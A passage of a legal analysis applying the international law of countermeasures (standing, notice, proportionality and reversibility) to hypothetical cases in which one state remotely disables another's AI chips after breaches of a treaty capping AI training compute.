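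- B owed the obligation to a group, and the breach radically changes the position of all the others as regards their own further performance. Under this third test, in Article 42(b)(ii), the breach injures every one of them, even if none has lost any money.

Case 4 is straightforward because B failed to stop an attack on A's hospitals. A either had an individual right to B's diligence or is specially affected by B's failure. A state whose hospitals are working normally has no such claim.

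Cases 2 and 3 concern the training cap. If A and B were the only parties to the treaty, B would owe compliance with the cap to A individually. A treaty with many parties is more likely, and A would then need to meet the second or third test. The second would be hard to meet, because A would have to show that B's training run affects it in a way that sets it apart from the other parties. A might be able to show this if B had trained the system to break into A's networks, but probably not if A can show only that B has a powerful new model.

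### Whether a training cap resembles a disarmament treaty

The third test covers what the Commission called interdependent obligations. Its examples are disarmament treaties and treaties creating nuclear-free zones, where each party's restraint depends on the restraint of all the others. It also mentioned the Antarctic Treaty, under which a party that claimed sovereignty over unclaimed territory would commit a breach that injured all the others. But the Commission wanted to keep the category narrow, and warned that even under such treaties a breach may not be serious enough to undermine everyone else's performance.

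A would compare the cap to a disarmament treaty. The MIRI draft supports the comparison, because Scher and colleagues argue that a halt works only if it extends to all countries. If only cautious countries stop, the others will carry on. A state that accepts the cap gives up an advantage on the understanding that its rivals are giving it up too.

B would compare the cap to an environmental or human rights treaty. When one state pollutes, its neighbours' restraint still helps, and no government may start torturing people because another has. The Commission noted that lawyers have sometimes confused obligations under such treaties with interdependent ones, although states do not owe them on an all-or-nothing basis. B could say that the cap exists to reduce dangerous training, and that each run the other parties forgo still contributes to that aim.

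A's argument is stronger if the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, because one state's success anywhere would defeat the purpose of every other state's restraint. B's comparison is closer if the treaty mainly sets a common safety standard.

Even under an interdependent treaty, a breach must be large enough to radically change the other parties' positions. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the cap without doing so. B's runs are ten times the limit, but B could point out that this is only twice the computation used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a 2025 model that anyone can download, which Scher and colleagues put at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A would answer that the same computation should produce a more capable model by 2030, as training methods improve, but it would need technical evidence about B's system to prove this.

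In Case 2, B could also argue that the secret run cannot have radically changed the other parties' position, because they carried on as before. A should reply that the test in Article 42 is the character of the breach, and that the others kept to the cap only because B had hidden the run.

A probably counts as injured in both cases, but this isn't obvious, given Joyner's difficulty in identifying the states injured by a breach of the NPT. Drafters could settle the question with a sentence providing that a run above the cap injures every party. The Commission accepts that a treaty may confer a right to claim. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, four states brought a claim against Germany for refusing a ship passage through the Kiel Canal, and at least one of them, Japan, had no particular interest in the voyage.

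### States with an interest but no injury

A state that fails all three tests may still have a legal interest in the breach. Article 48 allows it to invoke B's responsibility if B owed the obligation to a group that includes that state, and the obligation protects the group's collective interest, or if B owed the obligation to the international community as a whole. The state can demand that B stop the breach and repair the injury for the benefit of the injured state. It must also give B notice of its claim.

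The Articles leave open whether such a state may also take what lawyers usually call third-party or collective countermeasures. Article 54 preserves its right to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose to avoid deciding the point.

States have certainly done things that look like them. *Countermeasures* lists several examples:

- When Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States and other Western countries suspended landing rights for Polish and Soviet airlines, ignoring the suspension procedures in their air treaties.
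- In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, members of the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with Argentina at Britain's request.
- In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Britain stopped Yugoslav flights without the 12 months' notice its treaty required, on what it called "moral and political grounds".

Governments rarely claimed a legal right to take countermeasures in these cases. When the Netherlands cut off aid it owed Suriname under a treaty in 1982, it relied instead on a fundamental change of circumstances. The Commission concluded in 2001 that practice was sparse, involved few states and showed no clearly recognised right.

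A year earlier, a draft of Article 54 would have let a state take countermeasures on behalf of an injured state that asked for them, and would have let any state respond to the most serious breaches of obligations owed to all. China, Mexico, Japan, Cuba and Israel opposed the draft. Tanzania, which disliked countermeasures of any kind, called them a threat to small and weak states, and Russia feared that the great powers would act as international policemen. Spain called the draft correct, and Chile and Costa Rica also accepted the idea. The Commission then followed a British suggestion and left the question open.

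Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, reads this debate as showing too little support for the right. Christian Tams counts the same governments differently and thinks most would have accepted the draft. Tams, Martin Dawidowicz and Elena Katselli Proukaki all find enough state practice to support a right under customary law. Dawidowicz concedes that states seldom say they are exercising this right, but thinks their belief that they have it can be inferred from what they do.

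Hofer considers that inference unsafe because most sanctions have another explanation. A government may regard its measure as retorsion, or may simply be pursuing foreign policy. Her example is the Russian central bank assets that Western states froze in 2022. The G7 governments never described the freeze as a collective countermeasure. They later used the income from the assets to support loans to Ukraine of about $50 billion, while the European Union held back from confiscating the assets themselves.

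Hofer perhaps asks a lot of governments, which are often reluctant to call even an ordinary countermeasure a countermeasure. Still, an adviser would be safer following her view, because a tribunal could easily find the existing practice insufficient.

The trend in statements on cyber operations is more favourable. Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said in May 2019 that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the state that is. Poland, Costa Rica and Switzerland (in the statement described earlier) have since taken similar positions, and New Zealand has said it is open to the idea in limited circumstances. But Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough practice to support the right, and France, which had accepted the draft article in 2000, rejected collective countermeasures in 2019.

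### When another state holds the key

The scenario assumes that A can disable B's chips itself. Suppose instead that only State C, whose companies made the chips, holds the shutdown key.

This may not matter in Case 3. If C is a party to the treaty and the cap is an interdependent obligation, B's run injures C too, so C can act in its own name. In Case 4, the attack hits only A's hospitals. B's duty to stop that attack is hard to describe as owed to the whole world, so C may not even have an interest under Article 48.

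C should at least insist on a written request from A. The Commission observed that where one state was the main victim, other states had acted at its request and on its behalf. It compared this with collective self-defence, for which the International Court of Justice requires a request from the victim. But a request may not be enough, because C would breach its own duties to B by sending the signal, and it is far from settled that a wrong done to A excuses that breach. Estonia would probably accept the excuse, and Canada would probably reject it.

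C could reduce the risk by giving A the key. A would then decide on the shutdown and carry it out, so the measure would be A's own. Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act can itself be responsible, but if A's countermeasure is lawful, C has not helped with a wrongful act. If A is mistaken about the facts or the law, C could be responsible too, so it should examine A's evidence first. Sharing the key also would not work if C promised B, perhaps in the contract of sale, never to do so. C would breach that promise and again need an excuse of its own.

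### Demand, notice and an offer to negotiate

Article 52 still requires an injured state to first call on B to stop the wrongful act and repair the injury. The state must then notify B of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate.

The demand need not be a formal document. When Nauru sued Australia, the International Court of Justice took account of press reports that Nauru's president had raised the claim in his independence day speech. A should still put its demand in writing, because it may later have to prove what it asked for and when. A need not repeat a claim it put to B in earlier talks.

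Article 52 sets no waiting period between these steps and the countermeasure. According to *Countermeasures*, A may make the demand and give notice at almost the same time. A also need not wait for the negotiations to fail, and the *Air Service* arbitrators declined to rule out all countermeasures during talks. But the steps are meant to give B some chance to answer the claim and to reconsider once it knows what is coming, so A must allow some time for that. Ten minutes' warning in the middle of the night would hardly be enough. A shutdown triggered automatically when a sensor detects a forbidden run would give B no such chance, so it could not comply with Article 52 unless the parties had agreed to it in advance.

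### Whether speed or secrecy excuses notice

Under an exception in Article 52(2), an injured state may take urgent countermeasures before it gives notice or offers to negotiate, if they are necessary to preserve its rights. The exception does not cover the demand, which comes under a separate part of the article.

The Commission had in mind a state that empties its bank accounts in the injured state as soon as it hears that a freeze is coming. The rights that the injured state may preserve therefore include its right to take countermeasures. If B learned that A planned a shutdown, it could similarly protect its chips by disconnecting them from outside networks or replacing the software that receives the command. But if this possibility always made a shutdown urgent, no state would have to give notice of one. A should be able to show that B can in fact protect its chips within the notice period,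 and that A has no slower measure that would work as well.

The Commission's examples of urgent measures, such as asset freezes and stay orders, are temporary. A command that pauses the chips for 72 hours while the two states talk is easier to fit within the exception than one that disables them until further notice.

Some governments want more freedom than this for cyber operations. Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, said in 2018 that a state responding to a covert intrusion does not always have to give prior notice, because the law should not require it to reveal highly sensitive capabilities. Roy Schöndorf, Israel's deputy attorney general, said in 2020 that there is no absolute duty to notify. The Netherlands and France are closer to Article 52, and would let a state skip notice when it has to act at once.

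The urgency exception already covers cases that require speed. As for secrecy, *Countermeasures* describes the demand for compliance as a general practice, and both the *Air Service* arbitrators and the International Court of Justice in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* stressed this demand. A countermeasure is also meant to persuade B to change course, and B cannot respond to pressure if it does not know who is applying it or why.

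Wright's concern has some force where a state is exploiting an undisclosed flaw in an enemy's network, but much less where the chips' maker built in the shutdown and everyone knows it is there. B will notice within seconds that 100,000 chips have stopped. Article 52 requires A to notify B of its decision to take countermeasures but does not expressly require it to describe the method, so A can warn B of the countermeasures without explaining how it will carry them out.

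### How long a training run leaves for letters

How much notice A can safely give depends on how fast B's training run is progressing. The earlier figure of just under six days for 20,000 chips was based on the chips working at half their theoretical capacity, but large runs are often less efficient. A more cautious assumption is that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

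At that rate, 20,000 chips together perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP a second, so they reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours. The whole run takes ten times as long.

| | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Run reaches the cap of 10^24 FLOP | 35 hours | 7 hours |
| Run finishes at 10^25 FLOP | 14.5 days | 2.9 days |

Article XI of the MIRI draft has an unusually fast procedure for questions between parties. A state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, the Executive Council and the head of the Coalition Technical Body. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification.

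Suppose A sent its question at the moment B started a run on 20,000 chips. The run would pass the cap about an hour before B had to acknowledge the question. When the clarification fell due, B would have used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and nearly two-thirds of the run would remain, so A would still have something to stop after a five-day exchange. If B used all 100,000 chips, the run would finish two days before B had to explain it.

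These comparisons make the procedure look better than it is, because they assume A learns of a run in its first minute, which would seldom happen. Scher and colleagues accept that even five days may be too long. They hope the timetable is fast enough for parties to wait for the Executive Council's ruling before acting alone. That hope is reasonable for the smaller run but not for the larger one. States can agree on their own rules, so an AI treaty could let an injured party pause a suspected run for a few days if it gave notice at the same time.

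### Urgency in Cases 2, 3 and 4

In Case 3, A has all of January 2030, between B's announcement and its run, to object, to demand that B keep to the cap and to offer talks. If A does so, it has little left to do when the run begins. Suppose B starts the run on 20,000 chips at midnight on 1 February. A can repeat its demand and give notice that morning. If the treaty forbids only exceeding the cap, B does not breach it until late the next morning, so A would have to wait until then anyway. A could then act with about 13 days of the run left, without relying on urgency.

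A could plausibly claim urgency in Case 3 if B uses all its chips, or if A discovers the run several days late. The run would then be close to producing a finished model. B could copy and hide that model, which would make A's right to have B respect the cap for the rest of 2030 worth much less. A tribunal would still ask what A did during January, because a state that stayed silent for a month cannot easily claim that it had no time to write to B.

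A's claim to urgency is strongest in Case 4, where patients may be in danger and training time is irrelevant because the system already exists. On the dates assumed earlier, the attacks begin on 1 March 2031 and A warns B on 3 March. That warning counts as the demand only if it asked B to stop the company as well as telling B where the servers were. Once B has had a few hours or days to act and has done nothing, A can reasonably pause the chips running the attack and send its notice together with the command. The argument for sending them together is weaker by 10 March because A has had a week to give notice, even though the hospitals still need help just as badly.

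In Case 2, A has almost no basis for skipping notice. The secret run ended eight months before A learned of it, and waiting another two weeks would not weaken A's claim to reparation. B may make more copies of the model in the meantime, but it has already had plenty of time to do so. The January run does not make countermeasures urgent either, because it breached no treaty duty and would have finished by mid-January even on 20,000 chips.

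A could argue that notice would let B put its chips beyond reach. This is A's best argument in Case 2, but it would support at most a short pause. It does not explain why A could not first send B an ordinary diplomatic note asking it to admit the run and delete the model.

### When a court or tribunal has the dispute

Under Article 52(3), A may not take countermeasures, and must suspend any already under way, if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is pending before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. The idea is that A can then ask the judges for an interim order instead of taking countermeasures.

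The first condition protects A in Cases 3 and 4, because B cannot end a countermeasure merely by filing a case while its run or its inaction over the hospitals continues. In Case 2 the run is long over, so B could block the shutdown by bringing the dispute before a competent court. A should therefore find out whether such a court exists before taking countermeasures.

A tribunal that the parties have not yet appointed does not count, because it cannot order anything. Nor does the Security Council, which is a political body. The MIRI draft's Executive Council is harder to classify, but it looks more like a political body than a tribunal. It can determine that a party has violated the agreement and require it to give up hardware, but its members are governments, and one of them might be a party to the dispute. A also regains its freedom to act if B refuses to take part in the case or ignores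 an interim order.

B could also sue over the shutdown itself. In June 2017, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. They accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and interfering in their affairs, in breach of earlier promises, and described the closure as a countermeasure. Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which can decide disputes about the main civil aviation treaties. The four States objected that the real dispute was not about aviation and lay outside the Council's powers.

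In two judgments of July 2020, the International Court of Justice rejected that objection. The Court held that closing the airspace raised a question under the aviation treaties, even though it was part of a wider dispute. The Council kept its jurisdiction although the respondents intended to plead countermeasures, because that plea was a defence on the merits, to be considered later. The Council could examine matters outside aviation as far as necessary to decide the aviation dispute. The states made peace in January 2021, before the Council had ruled on the defence.

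If A's shutdown breaches a trade agreement with B, for example, and that agreement has its own disputes body, A will have to defend the shutdown there even though its complaint is about AI. The body may lack the power to examine that complaint, as the *Corn Products* tribunal did. Before it sends the command, A should list every agreement that the shutdown would breach and read the disputes clause in each.

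### What A's notice should contain

The Articles prescribe no form. A letter to B's foreign ministry that covered the following points would satisfy Article 52 and give A a record to rely on later:

1. **The wrongful act.** The date and size of the run, or the dates of the attacks and of A's warnings, with the obligation B breached and the reason it bound B at the time.
2. **A's standing.** Which part of Article 42 makes A an injured state. If C is acting for A, C's letter should attach A's request.
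3. **The demand.** What B must stop and what it must repair, limited to what it still owes. In Case 2 this means deleting the secret model and admitting the run, with no mention of the cap after 2030.
4. **The decision.** A statement that A will take countermeasures, when they will begin and which obligations to B it will cease to perform. A may leave out the technical method.
5. **The offer to negotiate.** The name of an official with authority to settle the matter, who is available at any hour, and if possible an offer to go to a tribunal.
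6. **The way out.** What B has to do for A to restore the chips.
7. **Any claim of urgency.** If A acts before giving notice, the reason it could not wait, together with a fresh offer to negotiate.

Article XII of the MIRI draft requires something similar from a state that takes "Protective Actions" against AI development. The state must publish its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and a commitment to stop once stated conditions are met. It may publish this statement when the action starts, or later if security requires, so the statement would not replace the notice under Article 52. The commitment to stop is still worth copying, because a government that has written down when it will stop is less likely to demand something B does not owe.

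## How much compute may be disabled

After A has proved a wrongful act and given B proper notice, it still has to decide how many chips to switch off and for how long. It could disable one data centre for a week or all 100,000 chips for a year. Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be proportionate to the injury, and Article 50 rules out some kinds of harm.

### What Article 51 measures

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", given the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights at stake.

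The amount of pressure needed to make B give in matters under Article 49, which limits the purpose of a countermeasure, but the Commission explained in *Countermeasures* that proportionality is partly independent of purpose. If the injury to A was slight, A may not disable all of B's chips, even if nothing less would make B give in. A clearly excessive measure also suggests that A wants to punish B, which Article 49 forbids.

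Some of the injury can be measured, such as lost money or computing time. The Commission said that the seriousness of the breach and the importance of the interest protected by the broken rule should count too. B's rights matter as well as A's, and other states' positions may also be considered. If A also freezes B's bank accounts, the freeze and the shutdown should be judged together, because a wrongful act does not expose a state to every combination of countermeasures.

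Under the Commission's 1996 draft, a countermeasure could not be "out of proportion" to the wrong and its effects, which is closer to the loose standard in Naulilaa. The final text requires the measure to be commensurate, because the Commission thought the negative wording might leave too much room for abuse. Neither version requires the countermeasure to match the wrong exactly.

A does not have to respond in kind either. It could suspend a trade concession instead of disabling B's chips. But a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one, so A has some reason to respond to a training run by limiting B's compute.

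### Pan Am's flights to Paris, 1978

The best-known countermeasure to pass the test arose from a dispute about changing planes. Under arrangements made in 1946 and 1960, American airlines could fly from the West Coast to Paris via London. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) planned to resume the route on 1 May 1978, with six flights a week in each direction. Passengers to Paris would change in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727. France refused permission because the 1946 agreement mentioned changes of aircraft only on French or American territory.

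Pan Am flew anyway, and on 3 May French police surrounded its plane at Orly airport, according to the award in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978). The captain had to return to London with his passengers still on board. The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On 31 May, its Civil Aeronautics Board ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal from 12 July, for as long as France kept Pan Am from operating its service.

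The leading example of a proportionate countermeasure is a suspension that never took effect, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July. The arbitrators approved the suspension, but the governments had agreed that the answer on countermeasures would be advisory.

The American measure was harsher than the French one. France objected only to the change of aircraft, whereas Air France would have lost its Los Angeles service altogether. The arbitrators still found that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate", because they considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. The United States had similar air agreements with many other countries, and France's position threatened its policy under all of them.

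It also helped that the measure concerned the same agreement and much the same routes, and that the United States had offered a quick way to settle the dispute. The arbitrators saw the measure as restoring equality between the two sides. A could similarly disable only as many chips as B used for its forbidden run, while offering to go to a tribunal.

The award is weaker support for a large shutdown. The arbitrators admitted that neither government had given them enough evidence and that their assessment was very approximate. One of them, Paul Reuter, voted for the answer but had serious doubts that the measures were proportionate. He thought that questions of principle should count only in light of their probable effects. A would therefore need to explain how B's breach is likely to affect the treaty, because an important principle would not be enough by itself.

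The arbitrators also urged moderation, calling countermeasures "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". They worried that disturbing a network as sensitive as air transport could have wide and unforeseeable consequences. Disabling a large data centre whose customers A cannot identify could have similar consequences.

### The diversion of the Danube, 1992

In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that there was a prior wrongful act but still rejected the countermeasure. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Czechoslovakia would build a power station at Gabčíkovo, on a canal that bypassed the old riverbed, and Hungary would build another at Nagymaros. They would share the costs and benefits.

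The project drew intense criticism in Hungary, and the government suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. By then Czechoslovakia had spent heavily on its part. After long talks failed, Czechoslovakia began work in November 1991 on an alternative called Variant C, which would divert the river on Czechoslovak territory.

On 19 May 1992, Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later. The Court rejected all of Hungary's grounds for termination in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Judgment)*. Necessity might excuse a failure to perform a treaty, but it does not end the treaty. The project had not become impossible, and neither the fall of communism nor new environmental knowledge had changed the circumstances fundamentally. Hungary also could not rely on Variant C as a breach, because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted any water.

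Czechoslovakia began to dam the Danube on 23 October 1992. It took between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water for its own use before returning it to the main channel downstream. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, argued that this was at least a justified countermeasure.

The Court agreed that Hungary had acted wrongfully, that the diversion responded to that wrong and was directed against Hungary, and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work. But it found the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its right to a fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the surrounding environment. Hungary still had that right despite breaking the treaty.

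Slovakia had also argued that Hungary consented to the river's diversion when it signed the treaty. The Court answered that Hungary had consented only to a joint project, and that this did not authorise Czechoslovakia to divert so much water on its own. By the same reasoning, B's earlier consent to shutdowns ordered by a body like the MIRI draft's Executive Council would not authorise A to disable B's compute on its own.

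The Court said little about how it had weighed the two sides' losses. It recognised that leaving the works idle would have cost Czechoslovakia a great deal, but did not compare that cost with the harm to Hungary. Vereshchetin (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*, thought the Court should have compared the economic, environmental and water-related effects of the breach with the same kinds of effects of the response.

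He compared the harms and found the diversion proportionate. Czechoslovakia said it had spent $2.3 billion by May 1989, while Hungary gave no figure for the damage Variant C had caused. Variant C's reservoir was smaller than the one originally planned, and an abandoned canal would have endangered the environment for years. Even if Czechoslovakia should have left more water in the old riverbed, he did not think this fault alone made the whole measure unlawful.

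Vereshchetin's method is easier for an adviser to use because it separates the kinds of loss, but the majority's result is the safer guide. A state that takes nearly all of something its neighbour depends on will struggle to justify doing so, even in response to a serious breach. A could argue that the case differs because B's chips are not a shared resource. But B would have at least as strong an objection to a foreign government stopping B's machines on B's territory.

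According to the press release for the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), Hungary and Slovakia each had to compensate the other for the damage its conduct had caused. If A disables too much compute, it may likewise owe B compensation, even though B broke the law first.

### Limits that apply to every shutdown

Article 50 protects some obligations from countermeasures of any size, so A cannot defend a breach of them by arguing that it was small.

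The clearest limit is the ban on the threat or use of force. In *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007), the tribunal found that Suriname's military action amounted to a threat of force and refused to excuse it as a countermeasure. So A cannot threaten to bomb B's data centres if the shutdown fails. A signal that pauses the chips without damaging them is hard to describe as force. But if the pause foreseeably killed patients, B could argue that it had the same effect as an attack.

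Countermeasures also must not affect duties that protect fundamental human rights, bans on reprisals against people protected by humanitarian law, or other peremptory norms. So A cannot respond to Case 4 by disabling B's hospitals, even though B allowed an attack on A's hospitals. The Commission noted that answering a human rights violation in kind is inconceivable, because a state owes human rights duties to individuals as well as to other states.

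A must also follow any dispute settlement procedure that applies between it and B. If their trade agreement sends disputes to arbitration, A may be able to suspend trade benefits under the agreement but not the arbitration clause, because B can use arbitration to test whether the suspension was lawful. For this purpose, the dispute covers both B's original wrong and A's response.

### Hospitals, payments and emergency services

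Ordinary servers usually store patients' records and bank balances, so disabling AI chips need not erase this data. But by 2031 B's hospitals may use AI chips to read scans, its emergency services to sort calls, and its banks to check payments for fraud. A needs to know which of these services would stop and whether they have a backup.

If a shutdown would stop emergency calls or urgent treatment, A should exempt the chips involved. Whether it should exempt chips that process payments depends more on how long the interruption lasts. Most people can manage without card payments for an hour, but after several days some will be unable to buy food or medicine. A need not exempt chips just because a company would lose advertising revenue or even go bankrupt, since the Commission accepted that countermeasures may incidentally harm businesses.

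*Countermeasures* quotes a 1997 comment on economic sanctions by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The Committee distinguished between pressuring a country's governing elite and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people. The distinction also fits a shutdown well. A wants to influence the people who decide whether to delete a model, but a shutdown that delays ambulances would probably harm other people.

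A would be unwise to rely on the argument that its human rights duties do not extend to patients in B. B's rights still count in the comparison under Article 51, and a tribunal is unlikely to ignore deaths just because they happened across a border.

B has a reason to exaggerate how many of its chips serve hospitals. A could ask B in its notice to identify those chips, and could give B time to move essential work elsewhere. If A disables only 20,000 chips, B can move the work to the other 80,000, but a total shutdown would leave B no chips to move it to. If B refuses to use spare chips, it bears much of the blame for the disruption, but A should still restore enough computing to keep emergency services running.

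Some of B's chips may also serve customers in State D. D usually has no claim merely because one of its companies loses business, but it does have one if the shutdown breaches a duty A owes to D.

### Case 2 in chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. At the cautious speed assumed earlier, B's secret run in June 2030 used about 6.9 million chip-hours. The table compares that figure with four possible shutdowns.

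| Chips disabled | Duration | Chip-hours lost | Multiple of the secret run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14.5 days | 6.9 million | 1 |
| 20,000 | 90 days | 43.2 million | 6 |
| 100,000 | 90 days | 216 million | 31 |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 876 million | 126 |

Disabling all the chips for a year removes about 20 times as much computing as disabling 20,000 for 90 days.

The 90-day shutdown of 20,000 chips could be commensurate. It would deny B six times the computation used in the breach, but the Air Service arbitrators accepted a response more severe than the original measure. B also deliberately exceeded the cap by a factor of ten and hid the run while the other parties complied. The run gave B a lead of about six months, and the shutdown would disable a fifth of B's computing for about half that time.

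B would point out that A has lost very little money and that the secret run has harmed nobody, which is a serious objection. A could weaken it by disabling the chips for two weeks at first and extending the shutdown only if B still refused to delete the model. The 90 days should be an upper limit, and the shutdown should end earlier if B complies.

The year-long shutdown of every chip is very hard to defend. It would stop 80,000 chips that took no part in the secret run, along with all the lawful work they do. In the Danube case, taking 80 to 90 per cent of the water was too much even though Hungary was still in breach. A's case is weaker, because B's breach is over and A would be disabling every chip.

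The purchase price of the chips gives a rough idea of the cost. If we use the earlier figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s and assume that a chip lasts five years, the smaller shutdown wastes about $31 million of what B paid for its chips, and the larger one wastes about $625 million. B's losses would be higher than this because its customers would leave and its engineers would have less to do.

The smaller shutdown would leave B able to train new systems. B's remaining 80,000 chips could complete another 10^25 FLOP run in under four days. This may frustrate a government, but it helps A show that its aim is reparation for the secret run.

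A's case weakens as B makes amends. If B deletes the model and pays for the investigation but refuses to apologise, disabling even 20,000 chips would probably be excessive. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that a state could properly take countermeasures merely to obtain satisfaction, such as an apology, from a state that had stopped its wrongful act and offered compensation.

### How Cases 3 and 4 differ

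In Case 3 the cap still binds B while its run is under way, so A can target the breach directly. If B is using 20,000 chips, A can pause those 20,000 until B abandons the run. If A acts with 13 days left and B holds out for all 13, B loses about 6.2 million chip-hours, slightly less than the whole run would have used.

If B is using all 100,000 chips for the run, A has a good argument for pausing them all, because none is serving a hospital during the run. A must still check whether B had planned to return some to hospital work. The pause should end once B drops the run and gives credible assurances that it will respect the cap for the rest of 2030.

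Suppose instead that B refuses for months to give up the run. Keeping 20,000 chips off from the start of February 2030 to the end of that year would deprive B of about 160 million chip-hours. That is nearly four times the loss from the 90-day shutdown in Case 2, but A would find it easier to defend than a similar shutdown over a past breach, because B could end it by obeying a rule that still binds it. As Vereshchetin observed, the sooner a state resumes performance, the less damage it suffers from a countermeasure. A would still have to consider the lawful work those chips could do, and should allow that work if the technology can block large training runs without stopping everything else.

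Case 4 involves the most serious injury but may call for the smallest shutdown. Patients in A are missing treatment, which matters far more than a lost lead in AI research. B's own wrong is its failure to stop the company. That is less grave than ordering the attack would have been, but it becomes harder to excuse with each warning B ignores.

If the company is running the attack on 500 chips, disabling them for 30 days removes only 360,000 chip-hours and may protect A's hospitals immediately. If the company moves to other chips, A can disable those too. If A cannot find the right chips, it may have grounds to disable some of the government's chips to make B act. That measure would be less precise, and A would have to explain how many chips it chose to disable. The hospital attacks would not justify disabling all of B's computing for a year.

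### Whether catastrophic risk justifies a larger shutdown

A may argue that these calculations overlook the main danger, which is that advanced AI could kill enormous numbers of people. If A's scientists believe there is a 1 per cent chance that B's new system will kill a million people, the expected loss is 10,000 lives. A year without chips looks like a small harm by comparison.

Article 51 makes this argument difficult because it refers to injury *suffered*, and A has not suffered a catastrophe it only fears. A cannot use proportionality to get around the bar on anticipatory countermeasures. The argument would also leave countermeasures with almost no upper limit, because a large enough possible loss would justify the same shutdown for a tiny breach of the cap as for B's tenfold breach.

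Danger still affects the gravity of the breach. A rule meant to prevent mass deaths protects a more important interest than a rule about filing reports, so breaking it is more serious. The Air Service arbitrators also looked beyond immediate losses. A can cite danger to justify a somewhat larger response, but it has to connect that danger to the breach. In Case 2, A can therefore rely on the danger from the secret model of June 2030, but not on the danger from the system B lawfully trained in January 2031.

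A also cannot hold B responsible for all the dangers of AI if other states are training similar systems. In a 2001 dispute over cotton yarn, the WTO Appellate Body refused to let the United States attribute all the damage to imports from Pakistan unless those imports alone had caused it. In support, it cited the rule that countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury. The case was about trade safeguards, but the reasoning would help B if its system adds only a little to an existing risk.

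Vereshchetin gave uncertain future losses less weight than the real and imminent threat that Czechoslovakia would have to write off its investment. This helps B only partly, because a threatened write-off is also a future loss. He also counted the long-term danger that unused structures posed to the environment. A could therefore argue that likely consequences of a breach belong in the comparison even before they happen. It would need good evidence that they are likely, which a 1 per cent estimate does not provide.

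The argument from danger is strongest in Case 3, because the run that A fears is itself the breach. But A can end the danger by stopping the run, so the danger is no reason to disable chips that the run does not use.

### When the chips cannot be disabled selectively

If A could not choose which chips to disable and had to stop all 100,000 at once, it could keep the total loss the same by shortening the shutdown. Disabling every chip for 18 days removes 43.2 million chip-hours, the same as disabling 20,000 for 90 days.

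Equal numbers of chip-hours do not make the two shutdowns equally proportionate, because proportionality under Article 51 depends on how the measure affects B. With a partial shutdown, B loses a fifth of its computing and can decide which work to postpone, while a total shutdown immediately stops every service that depends on the chips, including any that hospitals use.

Having only a crude tool does not entitle A to cause more harm. In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico*, a 2007 case described in *Countermeasures*, the tribunal found a Mexican tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued its aim without impairing foreign investors' protections. A may have to suspend a trade concession instead of disabling the chips.

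In Case 2, A could at most consider a brief total pause with plenty of warning. A 72-hour pause would remove 7.2 million chip-hours, about as much as the secret run used. Even a pause that short would be unlawful if it put patients at risk, so A would first have to confirm that hospitals and emergency services had working backups. A would have a stronger argument for a total pause in Case 3 if B was using every chip for the forbidden run.

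Case 4 is the hardest, because a total shutdown might save patients in A while endangering patients in B. A cannot use B's patients to put pressure on their government. It should first try to block the attack at its own hospitals' networks or cut the company's connections to them. If neither works, pausing the chips for an hour or two might be defensible, provided B's hospitals can safely manage without them for that long.

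Many of these problems would disappear if manufacturers gave each chip its own shutdown command and B kept a register of the chips that serve hospitals and emergency services. Even a separate command for each data centre would help. If B's chips were in five centres of 20,000 each, A could choose one that served no hospitals. A tribunal would have little sympathy for a state that had insisted on a single switch for all 100,000 chips and then complained that it could not disable fewer.

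## Making the shutdown reversible and ending it

Suppose A has decided to shut down 20,000 of B's chips for at most 90 days. It must still choose a method, because some methods leave the chips usable afterward and others ruin them. Articles 49 and 53 limit that choice and determine when A must switch the chips back on.

### What A must be able to undo

Article 49(2) limits A's countermeasures to not performing its obligations towards B "for the time being". Under Article 49(3), A must as far as possible take countermeasures in a way that lets it resume performing those obligations. Article 53 requires A to end the countermeasures as soon as B has stopped the wrongful act and made reparation.

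The International Law Commission modelled Article 49(3) on Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must not do anything in the meantime that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a countermeasure must be reversible but did not apply the condition, because it had already found the diversion of the Danube disproportionate.

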